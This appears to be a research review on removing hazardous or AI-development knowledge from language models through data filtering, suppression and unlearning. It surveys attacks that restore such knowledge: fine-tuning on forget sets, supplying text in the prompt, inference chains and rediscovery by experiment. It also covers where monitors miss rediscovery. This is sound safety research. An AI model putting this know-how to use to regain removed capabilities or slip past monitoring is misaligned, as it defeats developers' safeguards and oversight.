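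The second filter is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a passage was hazardous. It read only the documents that the keyword search had flagged, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers rejected a document if the classifier gave any passage a probability above about 1%. Nearly all the labelled examples of hazardous text were scientific papers, so they also had a model rewrite these as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other formats.

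EleutherAI compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining collection and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. The weak filter did the same for the main collection but used the classifier to choose what to drop from the final text, which removed 5.0% of it.

### What the filtered models knew

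Each model, including the unfiltered one used for comparison, had the same design with 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Any large difference in knowledge should therefore come from the filter.

Many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without reading the question. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three language models all gave the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. EleutherAI dropped those 405 from its multiple-choice test. It also ran a test scored by answer text, in which the model never saw the options together. Guessing scores 25% on both tests and on MMLU.

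| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, scored by answer text | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

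When scored by answer text, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when they could see all the options together, probably because they could rule out the implausible ones. Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, screened to remove hazardous biology, both gained only about two points on WMDP.

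The filters did little harm to the models' other abilities, even though the keyword search alone removed almost a tenth of the text. This surprised EleutherAI, which came to think that filters more often miss hazardous text than remove too much harmless text. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA has no obvious connection with virology, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

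In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered their model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. General performance stayed about the same, although the mathematics results were noisy. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

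Chen and colleagues found that a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was their best classifier on test documents written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. A filter for AI development could fail in the same way if its developer tested it only on tidy machine-written chapters about neural networks.

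### Retraining the filtered models

EleutherAI then tried to teach its models the missing biology. In this attack, it trained them on two passes over WMDP's forget set, which includes the papers behind the exam questions, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after the attack.

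The researchers also protected unfiltered models with Circuit Breakers. These models returned to the unfiltered score after a small amount of the same fine-tuning.

The contrast was even clearer after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that weren't about hazardous biology. The models with Circuit Breakers quickly recovered their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is strong evidence that Circuit Breakers had hidden the knowledge and that filtering had kept the models from acquiring most of it.

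Circuit Breakers worked better than filtering when the attacker put 16 worked examples in the prompt. Filtered models could also still use hazardous facts if someone supplied them in the prompt. Applying Circuit Breakers to a filtered model gave the best overall protection across the attacks.

The project also tested a version of the 2023 post's suggestion to train models on subtly wrong alignment texts. The researchers had Claude write subtly false and blatantly false versions of the WMDP papers, then added them to the final stage of training. They found no compelling improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helps a model exploit shortcuts in the exam.

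The same shortcuts may explain a result that seems to contradict the 10,000-step figure. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, a model pretrained on filtered data scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions after only 126 steps. But their attacker trained it on fewer than 800 other questions from the same exam. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the full set after training on 550 billion tokens. The 800 questions are unlikely to contain more biology than those tokens, so this model too probably gained mostly by learning the exam's shortcuts rather than biology.

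Even 10,000 steps isn't much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly 0.2% of the processor time used to train the model. EleutherAI accepts that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. It expects attackers to struggle mainly with finding good text, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly hazardous material would be harder to collect.

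That argument doesn't apply to published machine learning. Researchers post more than ten thousand machine-learning papers a month. If an average paper has 10,000 tokens, three months of papers would contain as many tokens as the whole attack used, and anyone can download them. The argument is much stronger for a laboratory's unpublished methods, because an outsider has no text to train on.

### Filtering words instead of documents

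A token filter can remove a few lines without discarding the whole document. For example, an article about the ocean might include the sentence "We corrected the forecast with a small transformer, trained with Adam at a step size of 0.0003, and compared it with satellite data." The filter could hide only the words from "small transformer" to "0.0003".

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested two ways of filtering medical tokens out of training. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This makes some sentences incoherent but leaves less for the model to learn from.

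The researchers needed labels for individual tokens, which nobody had. They made them using a tool that breaks a larger model's activations into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They marked tokens that strongly triggered at least two medical features, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that triggered at least one, so that the whole of a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be hidden. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which took little enough compute to run over the entire corpus. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

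In their most striking result, removing tokens from the training data of a model with 1.8 billion weights caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medicine. This means an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's pretraining compute to predict medical text equally well.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is easier to understand as a model size. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so training compute grows with the square of the number of weights. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so on medical text the filtered 1.8-billion-weight model performs like an ordinary model 84 times smaller, with about 20 million weights. By the same calculation, the roughly 30-fold slowdown from document filtering corresponds to an ordinary model with about 330 million weights.

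Their smallest model had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the sizes they measured. It also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing. They fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until each predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with token removal needed about 13 times as many tokens to reach that point as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

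When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this lowered performance on every subject. They then had to train larger models to get a good balance.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. After the researchers trained them to refuse health questions, the model with tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many ordinary requests. It had more trouble separating one branch of medicine from another. These results partly answer Barez and colleagues' worry that a model without dangerous knowledge can't recognise danger. A model filtered for AI development might notice that some code trains a neural network, but it would probably struggle to tell whether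 someone had tampered with the code.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering normally throws the rejected text away. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of it to push the model away from the subject, which was again medicine. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

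Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model because nothing stops the damage from spreading. In *DETER*, ordinary training continues between the ascent steps. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ascent steps oppose medical predictions while ordinary training supports useful predictions elsewhere. None of the six gentler objectives they tried gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

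Glarou and Jaggi kept two sets of the optimiser's running averages, one for ordinary training and one for suppression. When both used the same set, suppression seemed much stronger at first, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing the averages also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives these counts in millions. The RMU row shows what unlearning adds to filtering, because they applied RMU to the filtered model.

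| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by just over 20, and its advantage grew with model size. The model's error on biology questions rose modestly, somewhat more than with filtering alone but less than with token filtering or RMU.

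At 10,000 tokens a paper, 2.09 million tokens is only about 200 papers, and filtering alone lasted for only ten. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two projects measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical papers, which can improve a lot when a model learns the papers' writing style, even if it learns little medicine. EleutherAI tested whether its models could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their two largest models on medical questions during the attacks. The suppressed models did worse than the filtered ones throughout, but by the end they did no worse than the models with token filtering.

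They trained each model only once, and every method eventually failed. Their results also favour token filtering less than the earlier study's did. At 1 billion weights, token filtering held out for about twice as many tokens as document filtering, while the earlier figures imply a ratio of nearly nine at 1.8 billion. The model sizes and the amounts of text removed differ, so neither ratio can be safely applied to other models.

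Suppressing AI-development knowledge would push a model away from text full of Python and algebra. Restricting the ascent steps to individual medical tokens reduced the harm to the model's knowledge of biology, but it also lowered resistance, from 3.05 to 2.43 times that of filtering alone in the smallest model. A developer would probably face the same trade-off with statistics and programming, and it might be more severe because they overlap more with AI development than biology does with medicine.

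### Filtering ten trillion tokens

A hypothetical example shows how accurate a filter for AI-development text would have to be. Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, and 0.5% of them, or 50 billion, are about machine learning. A filter that catches 99% of this text misses 500 million tokens. If the filter also wrongly removes 1% of the other 9.95 trillion tokens, the developer loses 99.5 billion tokens of harmless text, about twice as much as the machine-learning text the filter caught. The table compares this filter with a laxer one and a stricter one.

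| Machine-learning text caught | Other text wrongly removed | Machine-learning text left | Other text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 5 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| 99% | 1% | 500 million | 99.5 billion |
| 99.9% | 5% | 50 million | 498 billion |

The remaining 500 million tokens are more than EleutherAI used in its entire attack. A model would learn less about the subject from them, because they are scattered through the corpus at about one token in 20,000, but it would still learn something.

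A model trained on imperfectly filtered data would mostly learn the basics. If the filter misses one document in a hundred at random, a fact that appears in 10,000 documents will survive in about 100 of them. A fact that appears in only 20 has an 82% chance of disappearing completely (0.99^20). The model would therefore probably learn that the Adam optimizer keeps running averages, but not which part of a particular architecture becomes unstable at a particular size. That might be acceptable, since the rarer fact is harder to work out and less useful to a bank or a hospital.

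Real mistakes aren't random, which makes both kinds of error worse. A filter is most likely to miss text that doesn't look like the examples its developer gave it, and the harmless text it removes will mostly be about neighbouring subjects. Losing 1% of a corpus at random would hardly matter. But if the corpus contained 200 billion tokens on statistics, curve fitting and large simulations, and the whole 1% came from them, the developer would lose half of that text. Average scores across many subjects could easily hide the loss.

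### Code, manuals and practice

A model can learn a surprising amount from stray fragments in its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from short French passages in some of the English documents it was trained on.

Similar fragments of machine learning knowledge appear throughout published software. For example, a public code repository for a weather model might be mostly about physics but include a script that trains a small neural network to correct the forecasts. A settings file might list the optimiser, step size and batch size, and a programmer might note that the error stopped jumping after she halved the step size. The projects that tested resistance to fine-tuning trained their models mostly on web pages and academic text, so we can only infer how much knowledge would leak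 through code.

A document classifier trained on research papers could easily label all of this as meteorology and let it through. A token filter could hide the settings, but the surrounding code would still show what kind of value belonged there and how the program used it. Hiding whole functions would leave broken code, which is poor training material for a programming assistant.

PyTorch's manual explains how optimisers work, and ordinary users need it as much as researchers do. If a developer removes the manual but leaves in thousands of programs that use PyTorch, the model can still learn to use the library from them. Removing those programs too would take out a large part of the scientific Python code in the training data.

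Filtering the pretraining text also has no effect on what a model learns later. Developers now train models on long programming tasks, in which the model edits code, runs it and receives a reward when the tests pass. If a task involves a neural network that won't train, a filtered model may find by trial and error that a smaller step size helps, and the reward will make it more likely to try this again. The model learns this from its own experiments, so no filter on existing documents could prevent it from doing so.

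A developer could drop every programming task whose code loads a machine-learning library. The remaining tasks would still teach a model to find what changed before a failure, track down a faulty machine and notice corrupted data, which also help with a failing training run. Many developers also train on text written by other models, which may explain machine learning in passing. EleutherAI's models had no training on programming tasks and none of the usual training to follow instructions as a chatbot, so the benefits it measured might not last through these later stages of training.

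### Small models and full retraining

The largest of the models in these attacks had 6.9 billion weights and answered fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly. Larger models might need less text to learn a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility of a sufficiently capable model learning a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses. The paper's own results suggest the opposite, since the compute slowdown grew with model size, but the largest model it measured had 1.8 billion weights.

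The choice of subjects probably also makes filtering look more effective than it is. EleutherAI's filter worked, although other researchers had found that removing toxic text didn't make models reliably safer. To explain the difference, EleutherAI suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, which don't depend on any particular fact. Knowledge of how a specific optimiser behaves fits the first description. The ability to debug a training run isn't a tendency like rudeness, but models probably learn it from a very large and varied part of the data, so it doesn't meet EleutherAI's condition for filtering to work.

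These researchers also did not compare filtering with the most promising unlearning methods. They used Circuit Breakers and RMU, which are known to be easy to reverse. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that student models distilled from an unlearned teacher resisted retraining about as well as models trained only on permitted data. However, its models had at most 500 million weights, and its attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

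Filtering is cheap only for a developer about to train a new model anyway. EleutherAI did all its pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and its models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. RMU, by contrast, needs at most a few hundred updates to an existing model. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter after training has to start again or use unlearning. One that wants a filtered model for release and a full model for its own researchers has to train both, unless it can confine the knowledge to a removable part of a single model.

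## Supplying or rediscovering the missing knowledge

Even if removal left no AI-development knowledge in a model's weights, a user could paste a textbook chapter into the prompt, or the model could find one with a search tool. The model might also infer a missing fact from related facts it still has, or rediscover a technique by experimenting.

### Text in the prompt

Language models can use information that they meet for the first time in a prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this defeats even exact unlearning. Let M be the original model, M′ the unlearned one and q a question about the forbidden subject. The knowledge is back in use if someone can find a context such that

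M′(context + q) ≈ M(q).

At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and anyone can show such a model the material. One paper, which presents an argument and no experiments, concludes that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. It predicts that filters will have limits too, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

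EleutherAI gave its filtered models an open-book test. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while laypeople were supposed to find the question hard without it and trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once closed-book and once open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one.

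Models with Circuit Breakers resisted giving the right answer even when shown the abstract. This makes sense, because Circuit Breakers leave the knowledge in the weights but scramble a model's activations on hazardous text, whether the text comes from a user or from the model's own memory. The method that keeps the knowledge out of the weights did not stop models from using the abstract. No model, including those with both defences, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstracts.

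The open-book test is easy because each answer is in the abstract. Repairing a failing training run using a chapter on optimisers is harder, because the model has to work out which passage applies and combine it with information from the logs. But the models tested were small and weak, and a stronger one should make better use of a chapter.

People disagree about whether a model should still understand text about a subject it was made to forget. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats the loss of this ability as an overlooked side effect of unlearning, and for AI development that seems reasonable. A hospital analyst who pastes in a page of the PyTorch manual wants the model to understand it. But if the model can do that, anyone can teach it the removed material by pasting in text, and a developer can't prevent this without also failing the analyst.

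In an experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered the score of a small model, Yi-6B, on some material from 78.9 to 0. Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised the score to only 0.01, and rewording the questions raised it to 0.03, while retraining brought it back to 78.2. This suggests that a few examples won't restore hidden knowledge. It is weak evidence of how an undamaged model would do with the right page in its prompt, because the five examples didn't contain the answers the model needed, and gradient ascent often leaves a model unable to write sensibly about a subject.

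EleutherAI argues that a model with search tools adds little when it finds hazardous information online, because the person using it could find the same information. This holds for someone who wants one fact about a virus. The argument is weaker for AI development, where part of the worry is that many copies of a model will do the research themselves at the same time. Those copies would be just as useful even if people could look up the same information.

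### Inference from what remains

Shumailov and colleagues use animals to show how a model can infer removed knowledge. In their example, a model has learned that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. If the developer removes "tiger" completely, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

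*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published in September 2026, tries to find the least damaging links to cut. Its main example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. A model that has lost this fact can infer it from knowing that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. The method has three steps:

- **Search.** Starting from Ron, the researchers ask the model for related facts and note the people it mentions. They also decode names from its middle layers that it didn't mention. They then ask how each person is related to Ron and repeat the process from there, looking for chains that end at Ginny.
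- **Select.** Another language model checks whether the facts in each chain really imply the target. The researchers then keep only chains made of facts that the original model holds with enough confidence.
- **Sever.** An algorithm picks the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. The researchers add these facts to the forget set and run an ordinary unlearning method.

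Suppose the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 70% that he is Ginny's, and 95% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% that she is Ginny's. Breaking both chains requires removing one fact about each parent. The pair with the lowest total confidence, 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, is the two facts about Ginny, so the model forgets who her parents are.

The researchers tested the method on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 facts from the novels for each. They scored each chain by how much confidence the model had lost in its weakest fact, with 1 meaning the chain was broken. The table shows the results for negative preference optimisation with a retain term. "Nearby facts" is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

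| What the researchers removed | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The cut weakened the chains in Qwen almost as much as removing all the supporting facts did, and it did much less damage, but it left the chains in Gemma much stronger than full removal did. Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma with two other unlearning methods reduced its score on a reasoning test to zero, which the cut avoided.

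The method also worked less well with more targets. The average score across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers suggest that their search may have found a smaller share of the chains behind the additional targets. Even with 100 targets on Gemma, their search kept 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a graph built from the novels found 2,794.

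A more basic limitation is that the score measures whether the supporting facts have become weaker, not whether the model can still reason its way to the target. The model could use a chain of facts that nobody found. The cuts also rely on methods such as gradient ascent, so someone who can fine-tune the model might be able to restore the links.

Family trees suit this approach because every link is a fact connecting two named people. In AI development, however, many chains run through general knowledge such as calculus. Models tend to be confident about such knowledge, so the algorithm would remove other facts instead where it could.

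### Reinventing twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing rediscovery. They had models unlearn 20 classic computer science algorithms, one at a time, and then set programming problems that call for the missing algorithm. The 20 include Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to every other point, and algorithms that search text for a phrase, compress data, multiply matrices or find the factors of a large number. The models were two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, one of which reasons at length before answering, and Gemma-4-12B.

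The unlearning had two stages. In the first, the researchers taught the model to say that it didn't know the algorithm. To get natural examples, they replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, recorded the original model's puzzled answer, and put the name back. In the second stage they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and another language model judged them. An answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. To discourage simple refusals, the researchers started each answer with words claiming that the model remembered the algorithm, and the model wrote the rest.

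To check the removal, they asked about 50 multiple-choice and open questions on each algorithm and had a judge look for signs of knowledge in the answers and the reasoning. On average, the three models showed no sign of the knowledge in 96%, 94% and 90% of cases. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to suppress, with no sign of knowledge in 72% to 82% of cases. These questions only test what a model will say. Retraining on related facts or reading the model's activations would have been a tougher check, because such tests have often found knowledge that ordinary questions missed.

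Each programming problem came with a required running time that ruled out slower methods. The model could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds to find a solution. After a failed submission, the same unlearned model, acting as a reviewer, explained what had gone wrong. The researchers made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help:

- no hint beyond the problem itself
- a general hint, which for Dijkstra's algorithm was to pick the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and use it to update its neighbours
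- a step-by-step description in ordinary language

The researchers also read every program that passed the tests, and found an error that the tests had missed. When Gemma was asked to find the value that fills more than half of a list, it wrote a program that picks up to 64 entries in turn and counts how often each one's value occurs. On some lists, all 64 picks would miss the majority value and the program would return no answer, so the researchers rejected it.

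The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts before and after unlearning.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 80.7 → 30.1 | 77.8 → 38.8 | 79.3 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary version | 38.0 → 6.6 | 39.6 → 13.3 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 → 35.2 | 83.3 → 40.5 | 84.3 → 73.2 |

Without hints, the models together reinvented 11 of the 20 algorithms. On a Chinese programming site's difficulty scale of 1 to 8, they reinvented 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 and none of the six rated 4 to 7. With a step-by-step description, the reasoning version of Qwen and Gemma each solved problems for all 20 at least once. These results show that a page of description in the prompt makes up for most of what unlearning took away.

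Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models have limited ability to make foundational inventions. They acknowledge that an unlearned model isn't equivalent to one that never learned the algorithm. Some knowledge may remain, so they treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what a model could invent.

The individual results support the caution about leftover knowledge. Gemma solved the problem in 88% of attempts after unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, up from 52% before, which is hard to explain as reinvention from scratch.

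But the rates could also be too low, because the unlearning may have taught the models to avoid reinventing the algorithm. The judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm counted a correct account of its central idea as forbidden knowledge, even when the model presented it as a fresh derivation. They also forbade suggesting that the problem could be solved with a priority queue (a list that always returns its smallest item first) or with a related method called Prim's algorithm. In one failed attempt, the unlearned Qwen proposes using a priority queue to pick the nearest point, which is essentially right, and then drops the idea because "that's the same as Prim's algorithm". This looks more like trained avoidance than ignorance. In response to a similar concern, the researchers say that they trained only on questions about concepts, never on the programming problems, and that the models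 did well once they had detailed hints. The success with hints shows that the models could still write the code, but not that they were free to think of the idea themselves.

A second experiment makes failure even harder to interpret. The researchers left the original models' weights unchanged and stopped the models from writing the names of algorithms by blocking the tokens that begin those names. For some of the algorithms, the table shows the percentage of attempts without hints that succeeded with this blocking and with unlearning.

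| Algorithm and task | Qwen: original | Qwen: unlearned | Qwen: names blocked | Gemma: original | Gemma: unlearned | Gemma: names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, shortest routes | 100 | 56 | 93 | 52 | 88 | 49 |
| Boyer–Moore, majority value | 96 | 0 | 96 | 95 | 0 | 81 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt, text search | 100 | 0 | 99 | 89 | 0 | 53 |
| Stoer–Wagner, cheapest way to split a network | 70 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
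| Pollard's rho, factors of a number | 75 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Strassen, matrix multiplication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 0 | 1 |

Both models scored zero on Stoer–Wagner and Pollard's rho when they couldn't write the names, although everything they knew about these algorithms was still in the weights. Their zeros on these two after unlearning are therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was gone. On the majority-value and text-search problems, unlearning had an effect that blocking the names did not. Qwen's zero on Strassen is not evidence either way, because it couldn't solve that problem to begin with.

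Some of the failures may come from general damage to the model. Gemma's average score on a competition mathematics exam fell from 82% to 68% after unlearning, and to 46% in the version that had unlearned one of the data-compression methods. The researchers also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### How many attempts are enough

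Someone trying to recover an algorithm needs only one successful attempt. The reasoning version of Qwen reinvented the Bellman–Ford algorithm, another way to find shortest routes, in 22.7% of attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.773^10) of succeeding at least once.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed. If its true success rate were 0.5%, 128 attempts would all fail about 53% of the time, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues found that new attempts were more promising than longer ones. The reviewer's feedback raised Qwen's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and a stronger reviewer raised it to 36.6%, but Qwen reinvented 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three cases, so what it tried at the start of an attempt seemed to matter most.

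Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify a successful one. These problems came with automatic tests and a target running time, which implied that a faster method existed. Someone looking for a better optimiser doesn't know whether one exists.

### Unlearning as a test of discovery

The idea for this study came from Yang (2025), who proposes in *Unlearning as Ablation* a way to test whether AI systems can discover things or only recombine what they have read. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, give it only permitted axioms and tools, and see whether it can derive the result again. A proof-checking program or a hidden set of tests would check the model's answer. Yang suggests the Knuth–Morris–Pratt text-search algorithm as one example, and none of Zhao and colleagues' models reinvented it without a hint.

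Yang calls for a much more thorough removal than Zhao and colleagues carried out. He would remove what he calls a result's forget-closure: every statement and paraphrase of it, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of reasoning that reaches it indirectly. He would then check for leftovers by probing the model's activations and briefly fine-tuning it. Zhao and colleagues removed one algorithm from their models but not the related ones. Qwen could still name Bellman–Ford and Prim while trying to reinvent Dijkstra's algorithm.

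Taken literally, Yang's definition makes the test impossible to pass. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a closure containing everything from which the result can be derived would include the axioms, and the model could never succeed. The tester therefore has to decide which knowledge to remove and which to leave, and the outcome depends on that decision. A developer removing AI-development knowledge has to make the same decision when separating an optimiser from the calculus behind it.

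Yang's experiment would also be useful to a developer who relies on removal. Yang hopes that models will pass, but the developer needs them to fail, so it would be a warning if models began to pass as they improved. His paper proposes the method but reports no results. A model pretrained on filtered data would be a better subject than one that has undergone unlearning, because nobody would have trained it to avoid the answer.

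### When rediscovery is slow and visible

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger accepts that removal can't prevent rediscovery. He expects it to help as long as a model either can't work out the missing knowledge by thinking, as with virology, or can do so only through long written reasoning that a monitor can read. For example, he says 2024 models relied on memorised patterns to write recursive functions (functions that call themselves) and couldn't have derived the idea from scratch, especially without writing out their reasoning.

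Both conditions become harder to meet as models improve. A far more capable system could rediscover more of the missing knowledge, in fewer steps, and perhaps without writing anything, so Roger doesn't expect removal to restrain it. He says developers need other safeguards, such as monitoring, against models rediscovering the knowledge or getting it from the prompt.

The name-blocking experiment weakly suggests that size helps. With names blocked, the Qwen model with 4 billion weights never solved the Stoer–Wagner or Pollard problems, while one with 27 billion weights solved them in 31% and 38% of attempts, respectively. The larger model still had the knowledge, so this shows only that it was better at reaching an answer another way.

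Some parts of AI development meet Roger's conditions better than others, and published techniques don't meet them at all. A model with a search tool can find out how the Adam optimizer works in seconds. The search may appear in a log, but it looks the same as one by a bank analyst's assistant. A model without a search tool could test ideas on tiny neural networks. At a minute each, 1,000 attempts would take about 17 hours on one processor.

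A monitor would also have trouble recognising the rediscovery. A reader can flag the sentences a model writes when it works out why it should hide its intentions, but a model that rediscovers a training technique writes that the error jumped, that a smaller step might help, and then that the smaller step worked. Any programmer's assistant might write the same, so although the reasoning is visible, it doesn't look forbidden unless the developer has banned all work on neural networks. If the model runs on someone else's computers, the developer can't monitor it at all.

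Unpublished engineering practice fits Roger's argument much better. Outsiders can't look it up or work it out by reasoning alone. They could learn it from large training runs, but these are slow, expensive and hard to hide. Removing this knowledge from a model would hinder a group that has stolen the model and has the processors for such runs but lacks the experience. It would hinder the laboratory's own assistant much less if the assistant can read the laboratory's code and internal documents, which put the missing knowledge into its prompt.

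Research skill falls somewhere in between. The problems Zhao and colleagues used had exact specifications and returned results within seconds, and the models still failed at nearly half of them. Research on new training methods has vaguer goals and noisier results, which should make rediscovery harder. But those models had at most 12 billion weights, and some of their failures probably came from the unlearning.

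Any delay may also happen only once, because a model that rediscovers a technique can write it down, and every later copy can start with those notes in its prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a written description raised the reasoning Qwen model's success rate from 30% to 72%. A developer who relies on slow rediscovery therefore also has to control what the model can save and pass on.

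## Keeping the knowledge and restricting access to it

A model's developer is best placed to remove AI-development knowledge from it, because the developer holds the weights, training text and internal documents that a thorough removal would require. But the developer also has strong reasons to keep that knowledge, since its own researchers rely on the model. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude writes most of its new code, and a Claude that knew nothing about training models would be much less useful to the company.

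Such a company may prefer to keep the knowledge and control who can use it. Training a full model for its own staff and a filtered one for customers would be the most reliable way, but very expensive, especially if the company wanted to offer knowledge of virology to some customers and of hacking to others. It could instead store the knowledge in a part of the model that it can delete, or leave the model intact and limit the help the model gives outsiders.

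### Choosing which weights learn from a text

In ordinary training, every weight can learn from every text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control which weights learn from which text. The model makes its prediction as usual, using all its weights. The training algorithm then works out how to correct each weight, and multiplies the correction by a number that depends on the text. In simplified form, each weight θᵢ becomes

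θᵢ − η·mᵢ(x)·∂L/∂θᵢ,

where mᵢ(x) is the multiplier for the text x, called a mask, and the rest is ordinary gradient descent. With a mask of 1, the weight learns from the text normally. With a mask of 0, it helps to predict the text but learns nothing from it.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. A fifth of the data was stories containing words like "forest" or "tree", and they wanted to remove the model's ability to predict these stories. They added neurons to some layers. When training on selected words in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original parts of those layers, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this removed the ability better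 than filtering did.

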